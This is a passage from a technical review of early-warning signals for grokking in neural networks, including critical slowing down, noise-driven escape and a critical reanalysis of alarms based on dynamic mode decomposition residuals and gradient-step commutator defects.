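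An earlier model of linear regression by the same three researchers has a critical ratio of 1, and its wait grows only logarithmically as the ratio approaches 1. They conjecture that grokking in general happens near critical points, and they compare their ratio to the training fraction in Power and colleagues' experiments, where networks generalize only above some minimum fraction. The conjecture is plausible, but the fitted curves don't require it. Notsawo and colleagues' curve for modular addition becomes infinite only at a training fraction of zero, and the exponential growth that Truong, Doan and colleagues found as they raised the weight norm doesn't become infinite at any finite norm.

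### A longer wait without slower recovery

Žunkovič and Ilievski solved two models in which the wait diverges but recovery never slows. In Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, the simpler model separates positive from negative numbers with a single threshold b. Positive examples start at a distance ε from zero. Training moves b exponentially towards a resting value c, which depends on the average of the training examples. The training error vanishes when b passes the smallest positive training example, m, and the held-out error vanishes when b passes ε. Without regularization, the time between the two is

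ln((m − c) / (ε − c)).

With m = 6 and ε = 1, the wait is 2.9 time units if c is 0.7 and 6.2 if c is 0.99. If c is above ε, the model never generalizes fully.

A disturbance to b fades at the same rate throughout the run, however close c is to ε. The wait grows because the threshold has to get close to its resting value, and it moves slowly there. The variance and autocorrelation of b would stay flat throughout the plateau, so an analyst would get no warning.

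Their other model separates two balls of radius 1 in D dimensions, with centres at a distance ε on either side of the origin. When the slower of two processes controls generalization, the wait is

ln(ε⁴ / (ε⁴ − 1)) / (2w)

where w is the weight decay plus 1/(D + 2). With D = 5 and a weight decay of 0.01, the wait is 0.2 at ε = 2, 3.8 at ε = 1.1 and 10.6 at ε = 1.01. Here too the recovery rates stay constant during the run.

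The paper is better known for its critical exponents, which describe how the held-out error shrinks just before it reaches zero. The error falls in proportion to the remaining time in the one-dimensional model, and to the remaining time raised to the power (D + 1)/2 in the ball model. Neither exponent can be used to predict how long the delay lasts. Žunkovič and Ilievski also note that typical training sets in both models show no real delay, and they had to shift the training examples away from the boundary to produce one.

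Recovery slows in Beck and colleagues' model, but the slowing would not be a good early-warning signal. The gradient on S contains a factor that shrinks as 1/t, so in the two-point version a small disturbance to S at step t takes about t/(σ²g) steps to fade. This recovery time grows steadily before and after generalization, with no change when generalization occurs. The gradients also shrink in runs above the critical ratio, which never generalize fully.

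### What could be drifting

The theory of critical transitions applies to a stable state that a slow change eventually destroys. In a training run, the obvious candidate for the slow change is the weight norm, which weight decay shrinks over thousands of steps. A network might lose the ability to memorize its training set once the norm is too low. The stable state would then be the memorized solution.

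Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir give a mathematical account of this slow phase in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. When weight decay is small, the weights first settle onto a connected set of solutions, as they would without weight decay. After a time of order one over the weight decay, they start to drift along that set towards smaller norms. They move more like a ball rolling slowly down a gently sloping valley floor than a ball in a bowl. Only weight decay pushes the ball back along the floor, so it recovers slowly from disturbances in that direction from the moment the network memorizes. A warning would have to come from slowing recovery across the valley, but the account doesn't require the valley walls to flatten at any point.

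There is also direct evidence that the norm is not the only drifting quantity. Networks grokked in Truong, Doan and colleagues' experiments even when the norm could not change, and in Prieto and colleagues' experiments while it rose. Another quantity, such as the strength of the general mechanism that Nanda and colleagues measured, could have been changing slowly in those runs, but nobody has yet shown that the memorized state becomes unstable as such a quantity grows.

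### Escape by noise

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes a delay before grokking during which nothing drifts. The networks are linear, with three layers and 170 weights, and have two features to learn. Regularization creates a separate valley in the loss for networks that have learned only one of them. From an ordinary random start, a network learned both features within about 10 epochs. A network started in the one-feature valley stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly escaping. A network that started with neither feature needed more than 10,000 epochs.

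They attribute the escape to minibatch noise, the random variation that comes from training on a few examples at a time. If so, the logarithm of the escape time should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. They tested this with five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, using 50 random seeds for each, and the straight-line fit had an R² of 0.991. The fit is good but less decisive than it looks, because the same five points would give an R² of about 0.91 if there were no barrier and the escape time were inversely proportional to the learning rate. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the predicted dependence on batch size is untested.

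Another doubt is that the paper treats the two-feature state as having the lower loss in its main experiments, which used a regularization strength of 0.32. Its loss formula implies that the one-feature and two-feature states have equal loss at about 0.295, and that the one-feature state should have the lower loss at 0.32.

If noise causes grokking, the indicators should stay flat, as before any noise-induced transition, and a rise found by looking back from the moment of escape would reflect the prosecutor's fallacy. The time already spent waiting would not help predict the time remaining. Escape times should also vary widely between runs with identical settings, with a standard deviation about equal to the mean, which is easy to test. In Howe's language models, 30 runs with the same settings all learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a much narrower range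 than random escape would produce. However, continuing repeated sequences is a different ability from grokked arithmetic.

Minibatch noise can't be the general explanation, because Notsawo and colleagues' networks grok even when every step uses the full training set. Random noise also seems insufficient. When *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) added noise of equal strength in all directions, held-out accuracy rose above chance but the network did not generalize fully. Real minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than others, so it might work better. Ersoy and Wiesner argue from earlier work that nonlinear networks have the same kind of valleys as linear networks, but they measured escape times only in linear networks.

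### Slow relaxation, as in glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a barrier that a network would have to cross to escape memorization and didn't find one. They estimated the volume of weight space that corresponds to each combination of training loss and held-out accuracy, for one-layer transformers on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67. In the two tasks where the models grokked, this volume did not shrink anywhere along the path from memorization to generalization, as it would at a barrier.

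They compare it to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves and then changes extremely slowly. They suggest that the optimizer similarly reaches a low training loss too quickly, and the tiny gradients there make the network slow to reach the solutions that generalize. Their optimizer, which adds random motion, reached these solutions in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, although the weight norm rose throughout.

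A map with only two coordinates can hide a barrier, because it averages over the other directions in which the weights could move. The study also covers only small transformers on modular arithmetic. But if the account is right, recovery is slow as soon as the network memorizes and need not change shortly before grokking. Autocorrelation would then be high early on, probably also in runs that never grok.

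### What researchers have tested

No study on arXiv appears to have tested rolling variance or lag-one autocorrelation on grokking runs. Some papers use similar language for other measurements. For example, Xu's "early-warning signals" come from comparing gradient steps taken in different orders.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Ping Wang, 2026) comes closest to a test. Using a method borrowed from a model of earthquakes, Wang places a network's gradient values on a random graph. Each value above the 90th percentile passes 30% of its size to its neighbours, which may set off more transfers. The size of the resulting avalanche is the number of transfers. Wang fits how the largest avalanche grows with the number of weights across networks of six widths, and tracks the exponent D of that relationship during training. On addition modulo 59, D averaged 1.12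 before grokking and 0.92 after. D stayed above 1 in runs that did not grok, and it differed between the two groups 100–200 epochs before held-out accuracy jumped in the grokking runs.

This can't yet serve as an alarm. D comes from comparing networks of different sizes, so it can't be computed for a single run. The crossing at D = 1 appears only after aligning the runs by their grokking times, which are unknown in advance, and it disappears on an ordinary time axis. The non-grokking runs also covered a different set of widths, which could itself change the curve. Ping Wang reports no threshold or false-alarm rate. In a second task, learning XOR, D crossed 1 in the opposite direction, so a monitor would also need the expected direction of crossing for each task.

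*Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) reports that the variance of a transformer's attention scores peaked before grokking in all the runs it tested. This variance is the spread of many scores at one training step, so it doesn't measure recovery over time. A peak can be identified only after the variance starts to fall. According to Howe, Hennick and Corlouer give no lead times or false-alarm rates for a related set of indicators based on an analogue of heat capacity.

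### How to run the test

A researcher could run the missing test with ordinary training logs. The sliding-window procedure described earlier needs a few changes for a live run:

1. Record the logarithm of the loss on a fixed set of training examples, starting when training accuracy reaches 100%.
2. Subtract a smooth trend fitted only to past values. A smoother centred on each point uses future values, which can carry the grokking event backwards into the warning.
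3. Use a window with a fixed number of steps. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) uses a quarter of the record, but nobody knows the length of a live run.
4. Recompute Kendall's tau at each step from the windows so far, and fit the surrogates to the early plateau.
5. Score the alarm on different runs from those used to set its threshold, including non-grokking runs with the same settings.

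The fixed examples matter because the loss on a random batch also varies with the choice of examples. If this variation has three times the variance of the real fluctuations, a true autocorrelation of 0.95 is measured as 0.24. The loss may also be the wrong variable to measure. In a model of cloud cover, *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* found no rising autocorrelation before the transition, and variance rose in only one variable. The analysis is therefore worth repeating on a few other measurements, such as the score gap and the sizes of individual layers' weights.

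The interval between records should be similar to the recovery time. Suppose recovery slows from 20 steps to 40. With a record every 10 steps, the autocorrelation between successive records rises from 0.61 to 0.78. With a record every 100 steps, it rises from 0.01 to 0.08, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

Slow recovery also makes each window less informative. If recovery takes 200 steps, the standard error of the variance in a 2,000-step window is about 45%. Only three non-overlapping windows of this length fit into the 6,700-step plateau of Notsawo and colleagues' example run.

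### What can imitate or hide slowing

Without momentum, the recovery rate per step is the learning rate times the curvature. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the recovery time and raises the autocorrelation, even if the loss surface stays the same. It also roughly halves the variance of the weights, because each random push is smaller. A schedule that lowers the learning rate would thus make autocorrelation and variance move in opposite directions. The test needs a constant learning rate, and even then Adam changes its step sizes as the gradients shrink.

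Momentum can hide slowing altogether. In the one-weight example given earlier, with b = 0.9, a ringing weight recovers in about 19 steps whatever the curvature, and recovery starts to slow only when the learning rate times the curvature drops below 0.0026. The curvature could fall by a factor of a hundred before then without changing the recovery time. The autocorrelation would still change with the period of the ringing, which an analyst could mistake for slowing.

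Minibatch noise usually weakens during the plateau, because the gradients of individual examples shrink as the network becomes more confident. If the noise amplitude and the recovery rate both fall to a third of their old values, so does the variance. A monitor that looks for rising variance would miss this slowing down, so autocorrelation is the better indicator here. Full-batch training has no minibatch noise. Its fluctuations come from the optimizer's own oscillations or from rounding errors, and the theory's formulas for variance and autocorrelation don't apply to them.

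A direct test avoids most of these problems. The researcher copies a run at some step, including the optimizer's running averages, and makes small random changes to the copy's weights. Both versions then train on the same batches, which cancels most of the minibatch noise, and the researcher measures how quickly their outputs on fixed examples converge. Marconi and colleagues similarly disturbed their laser, but they had no undisturbed copy to compare it with. Repeating the test every few hundred steps, in runs that grok and runs that don't, would show whether recovery slows before grokking. If the optimizer is near the edge of stability, the two versions may drift apart, and the measurement would then reveal little about the memorized state.

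## Raising an alarm when a local linear model stops fitting

Wang and colleagues look for any change in the pattern of training, rather than the specific change that the theory of critical slowing down predicts before a transition. They fit a linear model to each short stretch of a run and raise an alarm when the fit is much worse than usual for that run. Unlike Notsawo and colleagues, they report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a lead time on a separate set of runs.

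### From log-probabilities to a residual

Their networks were two-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the equations, in at most 6,000 steps. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick 100 training examples and keep them fixed. Every two steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each one.
2. Summarize the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.
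3. Join the quantiles from several successive records into one long vector, which then contains some recent history.
4. Split the run into windows of 500 steps. In each window, use least squares to find the matrix that best turns each vector into the next one. This technique is called *dynamic mode decomposition*.
5. Keep the ten leading components of the matrix. Starting from the window's first vector, apply the reduced matrix repeatedly to reconstruct the rest of the window.
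6. Compute the relative error of the reconstruction, called the *reconstruction residual*:

residual = √( Σ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² / Σ‖x(t)‖² )

where x(t) is the actual vector at time t and x̂(t) is the reconstructed one.

For example, if each record is a single number, a multiplier of 0.5 reproduces the series 8, 4, 2, 1 exactly, so the residual is zero. For 8, 4, 2, 4, the best multiplier is 0.571, which gives 8, 4.57, 2.61, 1.49. The residual is 0.26, nearly all of it from the last value.

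The average of the 100 log-probabilities is the negative of the training loss on those examples, so the method uses almost the same information as a loss curve. The quantiles also show how spread out the log-probabilities are. If the network gets worse on ten examples and better on the other 90, the average may not change, but the lowest quantile will fall.

Wang and colleagues say in one place that they join 4 successive records and in another that they join 32. With 4, each vector has 76 numbers and a window supplies about 246 pairs of successive vectors, so the matrix generally can't match every pair. With 32, each vector has 608 numbers and there are only about 218 pairs, so the full matrix could match them all perfectly, and the residual would come almost entirely from keeping only ten components.

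### Why a poor fit might indicate a transition

A linear map can reproduce any mixture of steady growth, steady decay and regular oscillation, up to the number of components it has. The residual should therefore stay low while the log-probabilities follow such a pattern and rise if the pattern changes within a window.

Climate researchers Gottwald and Gugole (2019) had already used this idea in *Detecting regime transitions in time series using dynamic mode decomposition*. They tracked the reconstruction error in a simulation of chaotic waves that eventually settled into a regular cycle. The error was about 0.23 during the chaotic phase, exceeded 0.6 as the system settled, and then fell almost to zero. In atmospheric records, the fit got worse around 1970, when the pressure pattern over the North Atlantic changed. In both cases the error marked the transition as it happened. Whether it could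 predict one was a question they left to future work. They also warned that the error can't show what caused a change, and that the cause could be a change in the measuring instruments.

They attribute the error to a system in transition moving too fast for the sampling interval. That explanation is unlikely to apply to grokking, because Wang and colleagues record every two steps and held-out accuracy takes much longer than that to rise.

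The residual is a relative error, so it could also rise for a reason unrelated to grokking. On the plateau, the log-probabilities approach zero as the network becomes more confident. If their random fluctuations shrink more slowly than their average size, the residual goes up. Networks without weight decay should show this effect most strongly, because nothing limits their confidence. They did have the highest peak residuals, averaging 0.78, compared with 0.63 for a weight decay of 1. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

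The fluctuations seem to be large. At a weight decay of 1, assuming no change from one record to the next gave a relative error of 38%. The linear model reduced this to 28% on records it had not been fitted to, so it captures some structure but predicts poorly even one record ahead. *Challenges in Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) describes sensitivity to noise as a leading unsolved problem with the technique.

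The fitted map may also help predict grokking. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023) applied the technique to the first 100 training steps of transformers on modular addition. Half of the networks trained normally and grokked, while the other half had a fixed weight norm and generalized without a delay. The map for the normal networks had a pair of components that grew over time, but the corresponding pair for the fixed-norm networks neither grew nor shrank. This difference might allow a forecast within 100 steps. But fixing the norm changes the training dynamics directly, so the growing components may only show that the norm was free to change.

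### The alarm on held-out runs

Wang and colleagues chose the alarm rule described earlier as a rule of thumb. It raises an alarm when the residual is above ten times the run's own baseline in two successive windows. They don't define the baseline, and if it uses later windows, nobody could compute it during a live run.

The test used four new random seeds, which gave 5 grokking and 12 non-grokking runs. It excluded runs with a weight decay of 2, which generalized early. The table shows the chosen rule and two alternatives that need only one window.

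| Rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Precision | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window above 5 × baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% | 1,774 steps |
| One window above 20 × baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% | not reported |
| Two windows above 10 × baseline (chosen) | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% | 1,068 steps |

Under the chosen rule, 4 of 10 alarms were correct, while 5 of the 17 runs (29%) grokked. The fifth grokking run triggered an alarm only after it had grokked, and counting that alarm makes 4 correct out of 11. A rule that raised alarms on 10 of the 17 runs at random would detect at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time. If only 5% of runs grokked, 8% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

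Some of the false alarms may have been on runs that would have grokked with more training, which Howe calls budget-censored. Networks without weight decay do eventually generalize in this setup, some only after 500,000 steps. But an alarm that comes hundreds of thousands of steps early is little help in predicting when grokking will happen.

The paper's figures imply that the alarm came 2,426, 1,562, 574 and 142 steps before grokking in four runs and 226 steps after it in the fifth. For the four early alarms, the 95% interval for the median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps, because an ordinary bootstrap interval extends from the shortest lead to the longest when there are only four. With the late alarm included, the paper gives a median of 574 steps and an interval starting at −226.

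The AUROC of 0.93 is too high to be consistent with these results. Wang and colleagues present the three rules as different thresholds on a single detector with that AUROC. But the 20× rule caught 40% of grokking runs at a false-alarm rate of 25%, and a stricter threshold can't catch more. Even if every looser threshold caught all grokking runs, the AUROC could be at most 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85.

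The likely reason is that the detection rate counts only alarms before grokking, while the AUROC ranks whole runs, including what happens afterwards. The residual keeps rising after grokking. In runs with a weight decay of 1, it peaked at step 4,374 on average, about 1,000 steps after the average grokking time. With a weight decay of 2, it peaked about 3,600 steps after. The AUROC of 0.93 is therefore evidence only that the residual can sort runs in hindsight.

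### When the alarm would actually sound

An alarm that needs two windows of 500 steps can't go off before the second window ends. If the recorded alarm step is earlier, the published lead times are overstated.

Wang and colleagues don't say which step of each window they record, but the positions of the peak residuals suggest it is the midpoint. With windows of 1,000 steps, the peak came at step 5,099 on average over four or five runs without weight decay. An average of five window midpoints can equal 5,099, but an average of four or five window starts or ends cannot. If they record alarms in the same way, each alarm would have come at least 250 steps later than reported. The table applies this correction and others to the reconstructed leads.

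| Step recorded as the alarm | Steps to subtract | Runs detected in time | Remaining leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of second window | 0 | 4 of 5 | 142, 574, 1,562, 2,426 |
| Midpoint of second window | 250 | 3 of 5 | 324, 1,312, 2,176 |
| Start of second window | 500 | 3 of 5 | 74, 1,062, 1,926 |
| Midpoint of first window | 750 | 2 of 5 | 812, 1,676 |
| Start of first window | 1,000 | 2 of 5 | 562, 1,426 |

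The number of false alarms stays at six in every row. In the last two rows, the alarm would flag a smaller share of grokking runs (40%) than of non-grokking runs (50%), which is worse than chance. Shorter windows, or overlapping windows that update the residual every few steps, would reduce the problem.

### A forecaster that knows only the weight decay

The test runs differ in weight decay, so the obvious baseline to compare the alarm with is a rule that uses only weight decay. The full pool of 41 runs consists of eight seeds at each of five weight decays (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2) and one "smoke run", a quick check that the software works. The smoke run must have had a weight decay of 1, because nine runs used that value.

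Without the runs at a weight decay of 2, the four test seeds account for 16 runs. The test set has 17, so it must include the smoke run. Five of the 17 then have a weight decay of 1, and twelve have a lower value. All nine runs in the pool with a weight decay of 1 grokked, and the test set has five grokking and twelve non-grokking runs. So if the counts in the paper are right, weight decay alone classifies every test run correctly before training starts.

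The other four seeds gave 5 grokking and 11 non-grokking runs. Only four of these 16 runs had a weight decay of 1, so one run must have grokked with a lower value. Over both sets, predicting that a run groks exactly when its weight decay is 1 gives the right answer for 32 of 33 runs.

Weight decay also predicts the time of grokking better than the alarm does. Runs with a weight decay of 1 grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps, so predicting that step for every such run would typically be off by a few hundred steps. In the five test runs, the interval between the alarm and grokking had a standard deviation of about 1,100 steps. Even if we knew the average interval, predictions based on the alarm would have errors about three times as large.

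The residual may still contain information beyond the settings, but this pool of runs can't show it. Every run with a weight decay of 1 grokked, so there were no false alarms to count. The same-settings test proposed earlier could use the weight decay at which the one exceptional run grokked, since other runs with that setting probably failed to grok within 6,000 steps.

### Other seeds, outputs and tasks

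On the four seeds that Wang and colleagues had used earlier in the project, the chosen rule detected none of the 5 grokking runs and raised no false alarms on the other 11. They attribute this to sensitivity to the choice of seeds and say that these runs don't validate the threshold. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the alarm were equally likely to fire in both sets, the probability of it firing on 11 of 17 runs in one and at most one of 16 in the other would be less than one in a thousand. Something besides the seeds probably differed between the two sets, and the undefined baseline is an obvious candidate.

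They also compared the log-probabilities with other outputs of the network on four grokking runs. With log-probabilities, the alarm fired on all four but came before grokking on only two, by 142 and 1,062 steps. With the network's raw output scores, it fired only after grokking, and with the highest-scoring answers or the internal activations, it never fired. The log-probabilities worked best, but the detection rate was lower than the four in five of the main test.

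The results on other tasks are mixed. On multiplication modulo a prime, the alarm fired on runs with a weight decay of 1, but with less lead time than on addition. When the training fraction and the modulus varied, it worked in some cases and failed in others, including with a training fraction of 0.5. The paper calls the evidence for transfer preliminary and gives no false-alarm rates for these tasks.

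At a weight decay of 1, the average peak residual also rose with network size, from 0.24 in a one-layer network to 0.63 in the standard two-layer network and 0.84 in a larger three-layer one. The alarm can fire on a peak of 0.24 only if the baseline is below 0.024. In the three-layer networks, the peak was between 0.82 and 0.84 at every weight decay, even though the average held-out accuracy ranged from 22% to 61%, so the peak hardly reflected whether a network had generalized.

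### Weight norm and added noise

The residual's peak also did badly compared directly with the weight norm. On the 22-run pool described earlier, the AUROC was 0.98 for the norm, 0.99 for the change in the norm, and 0.41 for the residual's peak. An AUROC below 0.5 means that non-grokking runs tended to have higher peaks, consistent with the high peaks seen without weight decay.

The residual detected three of the four grokking runs in the test set, with a median lead of 273.5 steps, while the norm never fired. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds so that each signal would fire on half of the non-grokking runs among the earlier seeds, and they concede that a fair comparison would need thresholds better suited to each signal. A late change in the norm would explain why it never fired, and Truong cites a separate study by Golwala in which the weight norm consistently lagged behind grokking.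 The residual's lead is barely half a window, so it could disappear once the alarm's true timing is taken into account.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training is more fragile when the residual is high. In runs with a weight decay of 1, they made small random changes to the weights and measured the gap in held-out accuracy between the changed and unchanged runs over the next 1,000 steps. With changes of about 1%, the average gap was 0.090 in high-residual windows and 0.029 in low-residual windows. With changes of 0.5%, the gaps were 0.107 and 0.034. The gap was about three times as large in high-residual windows at both noise levels, but halving the noise slightly increased both gaps, which is odd if the noise caused them. Each group had only four or five runs, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the effect of the noise level.

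To check that the residual isn't just a stand-in for the weight norm, the paper sorts the same runs by norm instead. The gap was 3.8 times as large in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones, but 0.41 times as large in high-norm windows as in low-norm ones. The paper concludes that the residual carries information that the norm does not. But it also notes that the norm tends to be low when the residual is high, so we should expect a reversed ratio even if the two signals were equivalent. Inverting the norm ratio shows that networks with a low norm were 2.4 times as sensitive to noise as those with a high norm. The residual was the better predictor, but the difference is too small to be convincing in about twenty runs.

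The larger accuracy gap in high-residual windows might also arise only because those windows are closer to the jump in accuracy. Suppose a small change to the weights delays grokking by 90 steps and has no other effect. The average gap over the next 1,000 steps is then 0.09 if accuracy would have jumped from 0 to 100% during those steps, and zero if it would have jumped later. Measuring how much each change shifts the grokking time, instead of the accuracy gap over a fixed period, would separate the two explanations.

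## Raising an alarm when gradient steps stop commuting

Wang and colleagues' alarm needs only the network's outputs, but Xu's also needs the weights because it tests whether the order of two gradient steps matters. Two steps *commute* if taking them in either order gives the same weights. Xu reports that gradient steps stop commuting long before a network groks.

### The commutator defect

At intervals during training, Xu measures the *commutator defect* as follows:

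1. Draw two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. From the current weights θ, take a plain gradient step on A and then one on B. Call the result θ_AB.
3. Go back to θ and take the steps in the opposite order. Call the result θ_BA.
4. Divide the distance between the two results by the product of the lengths of the two steps:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖h g_A‖ · ‖h g_B‖)

Here h is a fixed step size of 0.001, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at θ. Training then resumes from θ, so the measurement doesn't disturb the run.

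Order matters because the first step changes the place at which the program computes the second gradient. Let H_A and H_B be the Hessians (curvature matrices) of the loss on the two batches. Stepping along −h g_A changes the gradient on B by about −h H_B g_A, so

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ h² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a *Lie bracket*. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) and *Commutator Memory* (2026) use the same formula to study how the order of training data affects a network. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) shows more generally that batch order affects the result only at second order and higher in the learning rate. Dividing by the step lengths cancels h², so for small steps the defect hardly depends on h.

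A model with two weights, x and y, shows how the order of gradient steps can change the result. Let the loss on batch A be ½x² and the loss on batch B be ½(x + y)², and start at (1, 1) with learning rate h = 0.1. If A comes first, x falls to 0.9, then both weights fall by 0.19, ending at (0.71, 0.81). If B comes first, both weights fall to 0.8, then x falls by 0.08, ending at (0.72, 0.80). The end points are 0.0141 apart, and the A and B steps taken from the starting point have lengths 0.1 and 0.283. Dividing the distance by the product of these lengths gives a defect of 0.5.

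If the losses were x and x + y instead, each gradient would be constant, so the order of the steps would make no difference and the defect would be zero. But a defect of zero doesn't prove that the surface has no curvature. With losses ½x² and ½y², each batch moves a different weight, so the steps commute even though both losses are curved.

### What makes the defect rise

Xu treats a rising defect as a sign of growing curvature, but the defect also rises when gradients shrink. In the two-weight example, starting at (0.1, 0.1) instead of (1, 1) makes both gradients ten times smaller and raises the defect from 0.5 to 5, even though the curvature is the same at both points.

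This matters for grokking because gradients get smaller once a network has memorized its training set. With cross-entropy loss the curvature falls too, and if both fall by the same factor, the defect doesn't change. A tenfold rise therefore means that curvature has grown relative to the gradients, which could happen while both are falling. Plotting the gradient sizes next to the defect would show whether the rise comes from growing curvature or shrinking gradients.

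The size of the weights also affects the defect. Some networks give the same output when all their weights are halved, and this is roughly true of the parts of a transformer that come before a normalization step. In these networks, halving the weights doubles the gradients and quadruples the curvature, so the defect doubles. Weight decay could thus raise the defect by itself. It can't explain the earliest alarms, though, because at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1 it shrinks the weights by at most 18% in 200 steps.

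### The cost and the alarm rule

Each defect measurement takes four forward and backward passes, one for each gradient. Xu takes the median of five measurements, each on a fresh pair of batches, so one check takes 20 passes. Training needs one pass per step, so a check every 100 steps adds about 20% to the computation and a check every 500 steps adds 4%. The program must also hold several copies of the weights in memory. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), an earlier paper on modular arithmetic, used nine pairs per check and described the measure as computationally demanding and difficult to scale.

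The alarm fires at the first check where the median defect exceeds both

- ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three checks, and
- an absolute floor of 20.

The floor is there because the baseline can be close to zero, in which case random variation alone could exceed it tenfold.

### Lead times on three tasks

Xu tested the alarm on three kinds of task. The first is SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". Xu trained a transformer with about 1.5 million weights on 2,048 of SCAN's roughly 14,000 commands. The others are the Dyck brackets task described earlier and six arithmetic operations modulo 97. All runs in the table use a weight decay of 1, and the learning rate varies by a factor of 100 or more within each task.

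| Task | Runs | Grokked | Alarm before grokking | Grokking step | Lead fraction | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 13 | 12 | 11 | 1,700 to 115,000 | 44% to 97% | 1.18 |
| Dyck | 16 | 15 | 15 | 1,200 to 68,000 | 17% to 98% | 1.13 |
| Modular arithmetic | 108 | 72 | 43 | about 200 to 136,000 (averages) | 24% to 95% (averages) | 1.27 |

Xu reports 15 Dyck runs with a lead in one place and 14 in others. The table of individual runs lists 15, and fitting all 15 reproduces the published exponent and R², so 14 appears to be a miscount.

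For modular arithmetic, Xu fits the exponent to the 43 of 72 grokking runs "with detectable onset". This implies that the alarm did not fire in time on the other 29, so it detected at most 60% of the runs. Many of the misses were probably at the two highest learning rates, where networks grokked within 1,000 steps and memorization and generalization overlapped. But only 24 runs used those rates, so at least five misses came at lower ones. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm preceded grokking in all 12 runs, by 600 to 1,600 steps.

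The lead times on SCAN and Dyck depend heavily on the requirement that accuracy stay at 98% for three checks in a row. Xu also gives the step at which six of the runs first reached 95%:

| Run | Alarm | First at 95% | 98% for three checks | Lead to 95% | Lead to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
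| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

With the 95% criterion, the average lead falls from 4,733 steps to 800 on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN. The alarm still comes first in every run, but the network had already generalized fairly well during most of the reported lead.

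All three Dyck alarms in the table came at step 200, and the networks grokked between 2,700 and 7,300 steps later. Xu checked these runs every 100 steps, so if the checks began at step 0, step 200 was the third check. Since the baseline is the median of the first three checks, a live monitor could not have raised an alarm any earlier. An alarm that comes as soon as the rule allows may only show that training has moved the network away from its random starting point.

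### The scaling law

Xu fits the lead times with a power law, lead = C × t^α, where t is the grokking time. On all three tasks α is above 1, so the lead grows faster than the grokking time. Xu concludes that the alarm is most useful when training is slow, because it then comes earliest relative to grokking.

An alarm that ignores the network completely would produce the same pattern. Suppose it always fires at a fixed step c. The lead is then t − c, and the slope of the lead against t on logarithmic axes is

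t / (t − c)

which is above 1 for every run that groks after step c. With c = 1,000, the slope is 2 at t = 2,000, 1.11 at t = 10,000 and 1.01 at t = 100,000. A line fitted through such points has an exponent somewhat above 1, and the lead fraction, 1 − c/t, approaches 100% as training slows.

Xu's SCAN results are close to this case. The alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, about a fourfold range, while grokking times varied 68-fold. Replacing every SCAN alarm with a fixed one at step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for the real alarm. The high R² therefore isn't evidence that the defect tracks the time of grokking. R² is high mostly because the lead is the grokking time t minus a number that is usually much smaller, so t appears on both sides of the fit.

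The alarm step depends on the learning rate. Judging from Xu's averages on modular arithmetic, it rose from about 1,600 to about 8,000 as the learning rate dropped from 0.001 to 0.00003. But the grokking time rose about 50-fold over the same range, so the lead fraction still increased.

A power law with an exponent above 1 also can't hold for slow runs, because it eventually gives a lead longer than the run itself. The SCAN fit is

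lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

and it exceeds t when t is above about 40,000. One of Xu's own runs is past that point. It grokked at step 115,000, and the fit gives it a lead of about 139,000 steps, which would put the alarm 24,000 steps before training began.

The evidence that the exponent is above 1 on Dyck is also weak. The estimate is 1.13 with a standard error of 0.10, so it is not clearly different from 1. The exponent falls to 0.97 without one run, in which the alarm came only 200 steps before grokking.

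### When a network will grok

The power law can't be used directly to predict how long after the alarm grokking will happen, because it gives the lead in terms of the grokking time, which is still unknown. Solving the SCAN fit for an alarm at step 1,500 gives two possible grokking times, about 5,000 and 30,000 steps.

Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate had an alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. A third run with that learning rate had an alarm at step 1,000 and grokked at step 1,800. An alarm at step 1,500 could therefore come 2,500 or 14,500 steps before grokking, and no one could tell which from the alarm alone.

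The Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001 are worse, because an earlier alarm went with later grokking:

| Seed | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
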